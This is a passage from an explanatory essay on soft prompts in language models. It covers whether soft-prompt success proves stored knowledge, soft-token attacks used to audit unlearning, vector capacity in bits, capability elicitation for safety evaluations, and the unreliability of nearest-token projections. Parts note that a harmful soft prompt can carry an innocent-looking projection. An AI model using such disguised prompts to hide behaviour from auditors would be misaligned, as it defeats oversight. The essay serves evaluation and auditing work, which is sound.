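Trained vectors beat the handwritten sentences by 34 points on the easy facts and by about 9 on the hard ones. The 9 points are the better estimate of how much knowledge the handwritten prompts missed, though a hard fact might still follow some pattern that all three tests failed to detect. On one hard fact, the trained vectors led BERT to answer correctly that the Norwegian politician Francis Hagerup worked in Oslo, while the other prompts produced London or Copenhagen. But the trained vectors also led BERT to place Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

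*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports that soft prompts could make an untrained transformer predict sequences of coin flips quite well, but had very little effect on an untrained LSTM, an older type of network. Even without training, a transformer apparently performs some useful computation that a prompt can exploit. A randomized control should therefore have the same architecture as the model under test, or it may understate or overstate the vectors' strength.

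### Authors who never existed

It is hard to find a language model that was not trained on a given real fact. Researchers who study machine unlearning get around this by inventing facts. Unlearning means removing particular information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch, for example when someone asks a company to delete their personal data. TOFU, a common benchmark, contains questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. A researcher trains a model on them, applies an unlearning method to some of them, and checks whether the model still gives those answers.

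One way to check whether a model has unlearned information is to train a soft prompt that brings the answers back. If it succeeds, the information seems to have survived in the weights. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this inference in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* by including models that had never been trained on that information.

The researchers used chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and Llama 3 with 8 billion. For each question, they added trainable vectors after the text and took up to 3,000 steps to search for values that made the model produce the benchmark's answer. If the search failed, they doubled the number of vectors, up to 16. They ran every search five times and averaged the number of vectors needed.

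| Model | Vectors needed, Llama 2 | Vectors needed, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the authors | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on the authors | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained, then made to unlearn (seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

No two versions of the same model differed significantly (the smallest p-value was 0.509). When Chen and colleagues allowed 10,000 steps, one or two vectors were enough for every answer in every model.

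The experiment could easily have missed a small difference between the models, because the standard deviations were about as large as the averages. But an auditor usually has only one model, and would need a large, dependable difference to tell whether it still contains the answers. In Llama 3, the model trained on the authors even needed slightly more vectors than the one that had never seen them.

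The untouched model was as easy to prompt as the trained one, and flaws in the unlearning methods can't explain that. They could explain why the unlearned models were just as easy to prompt, since Chen and colleagues acknowledge that most of the methods fail when somebody rephrases the question.

In another test, Chen and colleagues used a version of Llama 2 from which its makers had tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books. It needed between 4.1 and 6.5 vectors, depending on the prompt format, while an ordinary Llama 3 needed 5.6. When the researchers reworded the questions by hand in chat format, the model gave out all the supposedly removed information, so this time the unlearning really had failed. The number of vectors did not reveal this failure.

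They also looked for a trace of knowledge in the vectors themselves by training a classifier to tell vectors made for the untouched models from vectors made for the trained ones. The classifier could memorize its training examples, but its results for vectors made for the unlearned models were unclear.

### A hundred and fifty random characters

Chen and colleagues then removed the question and searched for vectors that would produce strings of random characters. One vector could produce 150 characters, and ten could produce more than 400. Some searches got stuck, and they restarted these from a different random point, up to ten times per string. They tried only five strings at each length. They stopped at about 400 characters because of the computing time, so the limit may be much higher.

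They drew each character from 94 printable symbols, so each one carries log₂ 94, or about 6.55 bits. The whole string carries

150 × log₂ 94 ≈ 983 bits

There are 94¹⁵⁰ such strings, or about 10²⁹⁶, so specifying one takes about 983 bits. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has about 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits. Even if it stored nothing except random strings of this length, it would have room for only about 114 million of them, so the chance that it already contained a newly drawn random string is practically zero. A single vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, more than sixty times as many as one string needs.

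The vector must therefore have supplied the string, though the model contributed a way of turning one vector into a long sequence of characters. It is striking that such a vector exists for Llama, but the result shows that success with a soft prompt can't by itself support the claim that a model had stored the knowledge.

### How much a vector can carry in practice

The 65,536 bits are a limit on storage, and a frozen model may not be able to use them all. Kuratov and colleagues measured how much it does use. Their best-known result is the passage of 1,568 tokens that Llama 3.1 8B reproduced from one vector, but a count of tokens mixes two things together. The model can predict much of a novel without help, so the vector needs to supply only the rest. They separated the two by calculating

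C = H(text) − H(text | vector)

H is the text's total surprisal under the model in bits, the sum of −log₂ p over its tokens. If H for a passage is 5,000 bits without the vector and 200 bits with it, the vector has supplied 4,800 bits.

They tried three kinds of text with Llama 3.1 8B: old novels, fan fiction, and words drawn at random from a list of 100,000. The novels may well have been in the model's training data. The fan fiction could not have been, because its writers posted it online after October 2024, when the model was already out.

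| Text | Longest text reproduced from one vector | Average information supplied by the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Old novels | 1,568 tokens | 4,866 bits |
| Recent fan fiction | 1,568 tokens | 4,769 bits |
| Random words | 792 tokens | 4,541 bits |

The model reproduced fan fiction it had never seen just as well as novels it might have seen. Even the random words came close when measured in bits. A vector for this model seems to have a working capacity of about 4,500 to 4,900 bits, or roughly 7 percent of its storage limit. One vector is enough to reproduce a text whose total surprise is below that capacity.

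The estimate also holds up under the stricter test of Tarasov and colleagues, whose vectors for the same model supplied 4,391 bits on average.

This probably explains the null result for the fictional authors. Suppose an answer has a surprise of 100 bits for a model that has never seen it and 10 bits for one that has. Both figures are tiny compared with 4,500, so one vector is enough in either case, and counting vectors is too coarse to distinguish the models. An auditor could distinguish them easily by measuring the surprise directly, without a soft prompt. But an unlearning method can also make an answer more surprising while leaving the information in the weights, which is why auditors use optimization.

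The same figures can be applied to the invented soft prompt for Faroese bird names. Its eight vectors have a working capacity of perhaps 36,000 bits, far below their storage limit, if capacity grows in proportion to the number of vectors. Kuratov and colleagues found that it nearly does in two smaller models. The 200 names need at most 17,000 bits, so they would still fit twice over. (Answering 200 separate questions may use the space less efficiently than reciting one text, so the real margin could be smaller.)

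### What a crammed vector does to the rest of the model

Tarasov and colleagues found good reasons to doubt that a model knows a passage just because it can recite it from a vector. They measured 40 percent accuracy in free generation, which is already a reason for auditors to be wary of tests that supply the correct preceding tokens, since such tests give the model most of the answer as it goes along.

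They also tested how the vectors affected other abilities. For each question in two multiple-choice tests, they made a vector for the question's text and placed it in front of that text. The model still received the full question, along with a vector from which it could recite the question. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 61.9 to 40.8 percent. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it fell from 63.5 to 43.3 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent on either test.

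The effect was worse on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the model had to write out its answer. With a crammed vector, it produced no answers that the researchers could score. A random vector in the same place did little harm, so the damage doesn't come simply from adding a vector that matches no word.

To find where the damage arises, the researchers blocked all attention to the vector in some layers and left it intact in others. Attention is how later positions in a transformer take in information from earlier ones. Blocking it in only the first several of the 32 layers brought HellaSwag accuracy back to normal, but the model could no longer recite the text. When they started from the last layer and worked backwards, accuracy stayed low until the block reached the early layers.

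Attention to the vector was highest in later layers, at between 20 and 60 percent of the total, yet blocking any one of those layers changed very little. Experiments on Pythia and SmolLM2, two other model families, gave similar results.

So the early-layer effects that make the model recite the passage also make it worse at using the passage. Tarasov and colleagues call this "brittle steering", and it looks more like playing back a recording than recalling a fact. But the damage doesn't prove that an answer came from the vector. Their search rewarded only recitation, so it could damage other abilities without penalty. Other soft prompts can improve a model, as the one for mathematics did.

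Two further results make it harder to read a crammed vector as a summary of its text. Searches for the same passage that began at the same point but used different step sizes ended at vectors that worked equally well and were almost at right angles to one another, which is also a reason for caution about interpreting a soft prompt through its nearest real tokens. Recitation also requires only a small part of a model's layers. Tarasov and colleagues cut Llama 3.1 8B down to its first layer, trained it briefly to repair the cut, and could still make it recite an average of 97 tokens from one vector, compared with 1,438 for the full model.

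### Prompt length as a distance

Someone testing a model for dangerous abilities has the opposite worry, that handwritten prompts will miss an ability the model does have. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes using the length of a soft prompt as a measure of how accessible a behaviour is. If one vector is enough, the behaviour is close to what the model does already. If it takes hundreds, the behaviour is distant. For a model M, a set of examples D and a target error T, the conditional distance is

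C(M, D, T) = the smallest n for which L(M, D, n) ≤ T

where L is the error with the best prompt of n vectors that the search finds. Many tasks have no natural target, so Nordby mostly looks for the point of saturation, where one more vector no longer helps by more than a small amount ε:

S(M, D) = the smallest n for which L(M, D, n) − L(M, D, n + 1) ≤ ε

(The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which would count any improvement as saturation.)

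The experiments used small models from the Pythia family. The table gives the error of the 410-million-weight model on text or puzzles outside the training set.

| Task | No vectors | 1 vector | 4 vectors | 16 vectors | 64 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token of ordinary text | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Repeat one particular token | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
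| Predict the token eight places ahead | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Find a path across a small grid | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |

The top row is a control. Pythia's original training had already optimized it to predict ordinary text, so a soft prompt had nothing to bring out, and the error didn't improve. On chess, the most distant task, a 160-million-weight model started with an error of 2.40, reached 1.01 with 64 vectors, and was still improving slightly at 1,024 vectors, where the error was 0.91.

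A soft prompt needs about three vectors to make Llama 2 produce a passage about an invented author, whether or not the model was trained on that passage. The number of vectors needed for a single passage is therefore almost no help in judging what the model knows.

Nordby has a partial defence, because most of the tasks differ from those of Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues made a new set of vectors for every answer, so the search could have written the answer into them. In the chess experiment, one prompt had to work for all games. The search used games from November 2023 and the test used games from December. The vectors couldn't contain the moves of games that hadn't been played yet, so the improvement must reflect something more general.

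That something may still have come from the vectors. Even with its best prompt, the chess model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suspects that it had no real ability to play and that the vectors gradually improved superficial features such as move format. A randomized network like the one Zhong and colleagues used would be a good check, but these experiments used only trained Pythia models. If a Pythia with random weights reached a similar error with the same number of vectors, the prompt would be supplying the knowledge, and we would learn little about the trained model from the distance.

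The repetition task does less to rule out the possibility that the soft prompt supplies the answer, because the string to repeat was the same in training and testing. With one vector, the error was 0.158 for a single token but 2.82 for a string of nine. With 64 vectors, the error for the nine-token string fell to 0.0023. Longer strings may need more vectors because the vectors have more to store, as with the random characters.

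Counting vectors can also mislead when comparing models, because one vector can supply more information to some models than to others. Kuratov and colleagues found that one vector could supply about 431 bits to Pythia 410M and about 4,866 to Llama 3.1 8B. A behaviour that takes eleven vectors in the small model and one in the large model might therefore need the same amount of information in both. Nordby notes that larger models tend to need fewer vectors, and interprets this as a sign that tasks become more accessible. The two larger Pythias in Nordby's study can use similar amounts of information per vector, so capacity can't explain much of the difference between them, but it would distort a comparison with a current model.

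Finally, the measured distance depends on how good the search is. On the grid task, 64 vectors did worse than 16, probably because the search stopped too early. Nordby reports that most runs ended before converging, for lack of computing power. The number of vectors needed for Llama also fell from about three to one or two when the search ran longer. A measured distance is therefore best read as an upper limit, because a shorter prompt may exist.

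### Counting the bits that a search puts in

Soft prompt vectors differ in how much information they can hold, so it is more sensible to measure a prompt in bits than to count its vectors. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) recommends that every audit disclose an "injection budget", the amount of information the test itself could have put into the model.

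They work through an earlier audit that used 100 optimized tokens, all from the real vocabulary. With these in front of each question, an unlearned model got nearly 55 percent on a multiple-choice biology test of almost 1,300 questions. Each question has four options, so an answer takes two bits, and the correct answers come to

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

The prompt's 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000, can carry 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits, which is enough to encode all the answers the model got right. The problem is far worse for soft prompts, because a single vector for Llama 3.1 8B can carry about three times as much.

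However, a prompt with enough room for the answers doesn't necessarily contain them. The search had used fewer than ten questions and had no direct access to the other answers. Feng and colleagues tried to show that information about those answers could still get into the prompt. They trained a small Llama model until it had memorized the test, optimized a prompt on that model using seven questions, and gave the prompt to the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. The prompt may have carried over answers from the model that had memorized them, or it may only have made the original model better at multiple-choice questions. Optimizing a prompt directly on the original model with the same seven questions would help distinguish these explanations.

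The results on answer format are more damaging. With the optimized prompt, the model reached 53.9 percent accuracy when scored on its preferred letter, but only 26.3 percent when scored on what it wrote in its own words. The second figure is close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. An auditor who scored only the letters would have overstated how much knowledge a user could still get from the model.

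They also found a weakness in testing on held-out items. They trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of the fictional authors. It then did significantly better on questions about the other fictional authors. Facts about one invented person shouldn't reveal anything about another, so the questions must contain patterns that help a model answer them, like the ones Zhong and colleagues found in real facts.

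Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a measure that builds held-out items into the count. They take the training examples in order and record how many bits each correct answer costs just before the model trains on it. From each cost they subtract the average cost of a held-out answer once training is over:

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L_test)

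Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and L_test is the average loss on held-out examples. The formula was developed for training weights, but it can also be applied to the vectors of a soft prompt.

Suppose each Faroese bird name takes 85 bits to encode at the start. If the vectors only memorize, each new name still takes 85 bits when training first reaches it, and so does a held-out name at the end. The differences are all zero, so the EDL is zero, even if the model can reproduce every name in the training set. Donoway and colleagues show that training on random labels gives an EDL near zero for this reason.

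Now suppose that the first name takes 85 bits to encode, the second takes 45, and all later names take 5, as do the held-out ones. The EDL is 80 + 40 = 120 bits. The search has found vectors that help with every bird, and 120 bits is far too little to hold hundreds of names, so most of the information must have been in the weights. If the model had to learn Faroese names in general from the vectors, the number of bits per name would fall slowly over many examples and the EDL would be much larger.

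Some evidence suggests that real abilities behave like the second case. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's best performance when the model already has the ability. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap that the researchers were trying to close. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits.

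### Controls for the Faroese prompt

An audit of the Faroese soft prompt would need four controls.

The researcher should run the same search on a model whose training data contained no Faroese or, if none exists, on a copy of the original model with random weights. If the search succeeds there too, success on the original model is no evidence of stored names. The random copy is a weaker control because it is harder to optimize a prompt for it and it lacks everything else the original model learned. For private or invented facts, the researcher can use an ordinary model trained before the facts existed.

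**Random targets.** The researcher can shuffle the names so that each bird gets another bird's name, then repeat the search. The shuffled list has the same letters and lengths as the real one, but no model should have stored it. If the search fits both lists equally fast, the vectors probably supplied the real names too.

The search might use 150 of the birds and hold out 50 for the test. Some of those 50 names may be guessable. The oystercatcher is "tjaldur" in both Faroese and Icelandic, so a prompt that only makes the model answer in Icelandic would get it right. The researcher should report such names separately, as Zhong and colleagues did with their easy facts, and ask for the names in more than one format.

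At no more than 85 bits per name, the full list takes up to 17,000 bits. Eight unrestricted vectors can hold far more than that, so they are too many for this test. The researcher could instead let the search adjust only 100 numbers, which hold at most 1,600 bits, enough for about 19 names at 85 bits each. If the model then named 150 birds correctly, most of the names would have to come from somewhere other than the prompt. The bits needed for each name should be calculated from the probability the model already assigns to it, though. If the model predicts Faroese spelling well enough to halve the bits needed, 1,600 bits would cover about 38 names. Failure with such a small prompt would prove little, because the names might be in the weights and need a longer prompt to bring them out.

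## Replacing a soft prompt with its nearest real tokens

Those controls help show whether the Faroese names came from the weights, but the soft prompt is still eight vectors of 4,096 numbers each, which nobody can read. Nearest-token projection replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is closest to it.

The method is tempting because soft prompts and token embeddings are vectors in the same space. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, point out that other ways of adapting a model, such as changing its weights, have no such link with words. GPT-2 also makes a very similar comparison when it produces text, taking the dot product of a vector from its last layer with every token embedding and giving the highest probability to the token with the largest result.

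### Two vectors that become the same word

Suppose a model has two-dimensional embeddings and only two words, "good" at (1, 0) and "bad" at (0, 1). A dot product multiplies the matching coordinates of two vectors and adds the results. The soft prompt vector (0.9, 0.2) has a dot product of 0.9 with "good" and 0.2 with "bad", so it projects to "good". That seems reasonable, since the vector is only 0.22 away from "good".

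The vector (5, 4.9) has a dot product of 5 with "good" and 4.9 with "bad", so it also projects to "good". But it is about 6.3 from "good", almost as far from "bad", and 6.2 from the first vector. A network could respond quite differently to the two vectors, but the projection removes every difference between them.

The nearest token also depends on how closeness is measured. Suppose the model has a third word, "fine", with a longer embedding at (3, 3). Its dot product with (0.9, 0.2) is 3.3, the highest of the three, so the vector projects to "fine" by that measure, although "good" is still closer by straight-line distance and by cosine similarity. Even the embedding of "good" projects to "fine", because its dot product with "fine" is 3 and its dot product with itself is 1. A list of nearest tokens therefore means little unless its author states the measure and how close the tokens were,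 because the method returns a token even when none is close.

Much more information is lost with real vectors, since even a GPT-2 small vector can hold hundreds of times as many bits as it takes to identify one token.

### Word-like clusters in early soft prompts

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, trained soft prompts for T5, a Google language model, and listed the five tokens nearest to each vector by cosine similarity. The tokens in a list were often related in meaning. One list consisted of forms of the word "technology", and another of "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". The tokens nearest to random vectors from the same space did not form such clusters. In prompts trained on a set of yes-or-no questions, many vectors were closest to words like "science" and "engineering", and about a fifth of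 the questions concerned nature or science. However, the nearest tokens made little sense when read in order.

Some of these matches reflect where the search began. When Lester and colleagues started a vector at the embedding of a possible answer, that answer was often still among the vector's nearest tokens after training. A vector that moves only slightly will still have its starting token as its nearest token, whatever it has learned. But possible answers also appeared near vectors that had started at random points, so the starting point can't explain all the matches. The nearest tokens of a soft prompt can therefore contain some information about the task, but they aren't necessarily a reliable description of it.

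### Prompt waywardness

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how wrong such a description can be. Their hypothesis is that for any task and any text t, however irrelevant, there is a soft prompt p̃ that performs the task almost as well as the best soft prompt p\* of the same length and still projects to t:

|ℓ(p̃) − ℓ(p\*)| < Δ, and proj(p̃) = t

Here ℓ is the error on test data and Δ is a small number. To find such prompts, they added a distance penalty to the usual training objective:

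ℓ′(p) = ℓ(p) + γ · ‖p − E(t)‖² / L

E(t) is the sequence of token embeddings for the chosen text, and L is its length in tokens. When γ is zero, this is ordinary soft prompt training. A very large γ keeps the vectors at the text's own embeddings, so the model performs the task badly with that prompt. Khashabi and colleagues found that γ = 0.01 was a good compromise.

The researchers used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights, and five classification tasks: rating film reviews on a two-point scale, rating them on a five-point scale, sorting news by topic, separating subjective from objective sentences, and identifying what kind of answer a question calls for. The 62 texts were 32 instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 random sentences from a large text collection. They trained a prompt three times for every pairing of task and text and compared it with an ordinary soft prompt of the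 same length.

| Task | Accuracy of ordinary soft prompt | Accuracy when tied to an irrelevant text | Word overlap between projection and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two ratings | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five ratings | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

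An overlap of 94 percent usually means that one word differs. So on four of the five tasks, the projection nearly matched the chosen text, and the prompt lost no more than 2 percent of its accuracy. With one soft prompt, the model sorted news stories correctly 89 percent of the time, even though the prompt projected to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another prompt, used for rating films, projected to a line of computer code.

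The projections occasionally contained wrong words, and some of these were clues to the task. One prompt for rating films was supposed to project to a sentence ending in "passive sheep", but the sentence ended in "terrible sheep" instead. "Terrible" is one of the five ratings, and it also appeared in the middle of the computer code in another film prompt. Nothing else in either projection hinted at the task. But other prompts had stray words such as "Messi" and "GoPro", so a reader who didn't already know the task couldn't have told which words were clues.

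Khashabi and colleagues also tried tying soft prompts to five accurate descriptions of each task. From the accuracies they report, the average drop in accuracy was 1.6 percentage points for accurate descriptions and 1.1 for irrelevant texts. If a soft prompt's closeness to a text had much to do with its function, the drop should have been smaller for the accurate descriptions.

Very short prompts were harder to disguise. With four tokens, the overlap stayed below 60 percent, but with 14 or more it was nearly perfect and the loss of accuracy was small. Prompts were easier to disguise in larger models. On the two-rating film task, the relative loss of accuracy fell from 1.2 percent in the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights) to 0.2 percent in the largest (1.5 billion).

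They offer two reasons. The first is that a text has only one sequence of embeddings, but infinitely many soft prompts project back to it, because each token is the nearest one for a whole region of the space. The second is that a deep network can turn small differences in input into large differences in output, so even a narrow region may contain vectors that make the network perform many different tasks. This agrees with Kuratov and colleagues' finding that one vector can supply thousands of bits to a large model. Requiring a particular nearest token uses very little of that capacity.

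### Soft prompts that nobody trained to mislead

Khashabi and colleagues trained their soft prompts to project to the wrong text, and also started every search at that text's embeddings. They showed that a soft prompt can have a readable projection that is completely wrong, but not how often this happens with ordinary soft prompts. This possibility matters most when a soft prompt comes from a stranger because, as they warn, a harmful prompt could have an innocent-looking projection.

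*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) shows that projection can also fail without any such pressure. The researchers trained four soft prompts of ten vectors each to make a small Qwen model add or multiply lists of one-digit or two-digit numbers, with no instruction in words. With these prompts, the model gave the exact answer for 86 to 100 percent of new examples. All 40 vectors had the same nearest token, a rare symbol from musical notation, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The prompts for adding and multiplying therefore projected to the same text, which can't explain why the model added with one prompt and multiplied with another.

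Part of the problem may be that even the nearest tokens are far from the soft prompt. Bailey and colleagues found that soft prompts lie in regions of embedding space separate from those of natural language, and concluded that comparing them directly with words may be misleading. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* that token embeddings are so sparse that a trained vector is likely to be far from all of them. The model also never receives the points between tokens during its own training, so its behaviour may change abruptly there.

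But a soft prompt's closeness to real tokens doesn't make its projection trustworthy either. The prompts of Khashabi and colleagues stayed close to their texts, and the soft prompt for mathematics stayed close to its starting tokens. Where a soft prompt lies seems to depend on where the search started and on how long and how fast it moved the prompt. Researchers can check a projection by training the same prompt from several starting texts. If the nearest tokens change with the starting text but the performance doesn't, the tokens reflect the search more than the task.

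### Moving a learned vector to another model

Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, ran this check on a large scale with models that connect words and pictures. They trained single vectors to stand for visual concepts such as a particular vase or a black Labrador, using eight pictures of each. They did this for 40 concepts and three models: Stable Diffusion, which generates images, OWL-v2, which locates objects, and a classifier from the CLIP family. Each search started from one of ten words (the anchor) and had to stay within a set distance of it:

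‖v − a‖ / min ‖w − a‖ ≤ δ

Here v is the learned vector, a is the anchor's embedding, and the minimum is the distance from the anchor to its nearest neighbour w among the other tokens. If δ is 0.5, the vector can move at most half that distance from the anchor, so no other token is closer to the vector than the anchor is. With four values of δ, the study produced 4,800 vectors.

Performance stopped improving at δ = 0.5. Vectors anchored to unrelated words worked about as well as those anchored to the right word. For instance, one vector was closest to "cat" but made Stable Diffusion draw a vase.

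The anchor did matter in the early layers of Stable Diffusion's text encoder. Trabucco and colleagues took a vector anchored to "strawberry" and trained to produce a sombrero, and cut off the encoder after various numbers of layers. The model generated a strawberry when they kept only the early layers, and a sombrero only when they also kept the later ones. So the nearest word can correctly predict how a model first processes a vector but wrongly predict the output.

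They also tested whether a learned vector has a meaning that other models share. For each pair of models, they fitted a linear map from one embedding space to the other, using more than 40,000 words that both models know:

T = (YᵀY)⁻¹YᵀX

Each row of Y is a word's embedding in the first model, and the matching row of X is the same word's embedding in the second. The anchor words' embeddings, which were left out of the fitting, worked nearly as well after the move as the second model's own embeddings, but the learned vectors lost much of their effect. If a learned vector worked the way a word does, we would expect it to keep its effect after the move as well as a word does.

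The losses varied widely. An earlier version of the study, *Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models* (Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues, 2024), reports that when moved to image generation, vectors trained for classification reached up to 84 percent of normal performance, and vectors trained for detection at most 30 percent. The vectors that transferred well mostly represented common classes of object. Details of a particular object disappeared, and the moved vector often acted like the nearest ordinary word. This suggests that the anchor is often the part of the vector that works in both models, while the part that training added works only in the original model.

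Another possible explanation is that a map fitted to words doesn't correctly transfer small departures from them. Trabucco and colleagues found that random vectors near a word also work after being mapped, so leaving the exact word isn't enough to make the map fail. But a random vector near "cat" passes this test if it still acts like "cat", so the test doesn't show that the map would preserve meaningful fine detail.

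Some learned prompts carry over to a related model. In its main experiments, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* used soft prompts of one to three vectors to help a Qwen model locate objects in specialized pictures, such as aerial photographs. The same vectors were then used in a newer Qwen model. They raised its average score on 20 datasets from 9.9 to 10.7 out of 100, with gains on 13 datasets and losses on the other seven. The original model had reached 14.7 with these prompts. A soft prompt can have some meaning that two related models share, but its effect on the second model is hard to predict.

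### Projecting during the search

One way to avoid a bad projection at the end of training is to project at every step. Wen, Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, introduced a method of this kind called PEZ. It keeps a set of free vectors ξ but measures the error only on real tokens. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) describes the steps. The program projects the free vectors to their nearest tokens, calculates the gradient of the error at those tokens, and uses it to move the free vectors:

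ξₜ₊₁ = ξₜ − α · ∇L(proj(ξₜ))

The free vectors are necessary because rounding would otherwise undo small steps. In the two-word example, suppose the search starts at "good", (1, 0), and the gradient gives a step of (−0.1, +0.1), which leads to (0.9, 0.1). If the program rounded that to the nearest token and continued from there, it would return to (1, 0) every time. PEZ instead continues from (0.9, 0.1), still using the gradient at "good". After six such steps, the free vector is at (0.4, 0.6) and the nearest token changes to "bad".

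PEZ measures the error on real tokens, so its result is a string that anyone can type, and the measured performance is that of the string itself. However, the string doesn't explain an existing soft prompt, because it comes from a separate search and may work for different reasons.

PEZ can also fail to find anything useful. Patel and colleagues tried it on T5-small with the yes-or-no questions that Lester and colleagues had used. The best of five soft prompts got 62 percent right, while PEZ got 38 percent, the same as no prompt. They infer that PEZ didn't converge. But the two scores add up to 100 percent, as they would if the model answered "no" to every question without the soft prompt and "yes" to every question with it. In that case, the soft prompt had learned almost nothing either, so the comparison is a poor test of PEZ.

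### Paying for readable text

Real tokens can still form gibberish, so some methods also penalize unlikely text. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) combined a fluency constraint with Langevin dynamics, a search that adds random noise to each gradient step, to collect many prompts that are both effective and fluent. Khashabi and colleagues warn that if the search measures performance on free vectors and readability on their projection, it can do well on both even when the readable text has nothing to do with the task. Measuring both on the same real tokens, as PEZ would, prevents this.

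Patel and colleagues measured how much performance prompts lose when they are made more readable. They used RLPrompt, a method that trains a small add-on to a language model to write prompts by trial and error. The prompts were meant to make DistilGPT2, a small model, classify film reviews as positive or negative. To make the prompts more readable, the researchers added a penalty for high perplexity, calculated with a larger GPT-2.

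| What the search rewarded | Accuracy, 5 tokens | Accuracy, 15 tokens | Example with 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 81% | 78% | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| Accuracy, with a small perplexity penalty | 71% | 69% | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
| Low perplexity only | 50% | 50% | Site Style Set Style : |

The penalty lowered performance by about ten points, and the resulting prompts still aren't readable. These figures show a trade-off between perplexity and performance, not the fundamental trade-off between interpretability and performance that Patel and colleagues describe. The search lowered perplexity by using common computing words and repetition. One 15-token prompt consisted mostly of "Site", "Manager" and "State" repeated, which is predictable but explains nothing about film reviews.

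Results were somewhat better when the task was to rewrite restaurant and shop reviews in another style. A moderate penalty reduced the overall content score by about 10 percent and replaced fragments such as "Ggrated" with ordinary words such as "description". A stronger penalty stopped the search from making any progress. All these models are small by current standards, and a readable prompt might reduce performance much less in a model that follows written instructions well.

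### Running the projected text

A projection has to pass a direct test before anyone uses it to explain a soft prompt. The researcher removes the vectors, puts the projected text in their place, and measures how much of the effect survives:

s = (A_text − A_base) / (A_soft − A_base)

A_soft is the score with the soft prompt, A_text is the score with the projected text, and A_base is the score with neither. If s is 1, the projected text changes the score as much as the soft prompt does, and if s is 0, it doesn't change the score.

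Patel and colleagues propose a similar measure, the difference in performance between a soft prompt and its projection. It leaves out the baseline, so a soft prompt with no effect gets a perfect score if its projection also has no effect. They say that when a soft prompt does improve performance, the projected text loses all of the improvement.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports a milder loss on nine of its object-location datasets. The average score was 8.9 without a prompt, 13.1 with the trained vectors and 9.9 with their nearest tokens. The researchers state that about 33 percent of the gain survives, but this figure covers only the six datasets on which the tokens beat the baseline. On two others, the tokens made the model worse, and on the ninth, nothing had any effect. Across all nine, the surviving share is about 24 percent. (A model trained to put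 soft prompts into words does better than nearest tokens in some respects. Kongsomjit and colleagues report that its texts keep 32 percent of the soft prompt's performance, though that is a share of the whole score and not of the gain.)

Even the 24 percent may not reflect what the vectors learned, because they all started as a single space character and their nearest text tokens stayed close to it. Adding almost any short text to a prompt can change a model's score a little, so a better baseline would put the starting tokens, or random tokens, in the same positions. The same researchers also replaced the vectors with the nearest pieces of images, which this model also takes in as vectors. The average score fell to 5.3, well below the baseline, and on three datasets the model produced no usable answer. Yet when they left the object's name out of the question during training, the nearest image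 pieces did show the object, so a projection can give a correct hint about a soft prompt even when it is useless as a replacement.

For the Faroese soft prompt, the researcher would test the eight nearest tokens on the 50 birds held out of the search. Suppose the model names 4 birds correctly with the starting tokens, 44 with the soft prompt and 6 with the projected text. Then s is (6 − 4)/(44 − 4), or 5 percent, and we learn almost nothing from the projected tokens about why the soft prompt works, even if one of them is "Faroese". Some other text might still work, since projection tries only one.

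If the model named 40 birds with the projected text, s would be 90 percent. The researcher would have a string that a user could type, which is enough for a reachability claim. To use the string as an explanation, the researcher should also compare the answers bird by bird, because two prompts can have equal scores and make different mistakes. It would also help to change the words one at a time. If removing "Faroese" makes no difference but removing a stray punctuation mark ruins the result, the text works for a reason other than its meaning, which may also be true of the garbled strings of Melamed and colleagues.

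## Asking a model to put a soft prompt into words

Nearest-token projection treats each vector in a soft prompt separately and never runs the network on the prompt. But the network combines the vectors with one another and with the user's text, layer by layer, so their meaning to the model probably forms during that processing. Several groups have therefore passed a soft prompt through a model and had a model, usually the same one, describe it.

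### Asking outright

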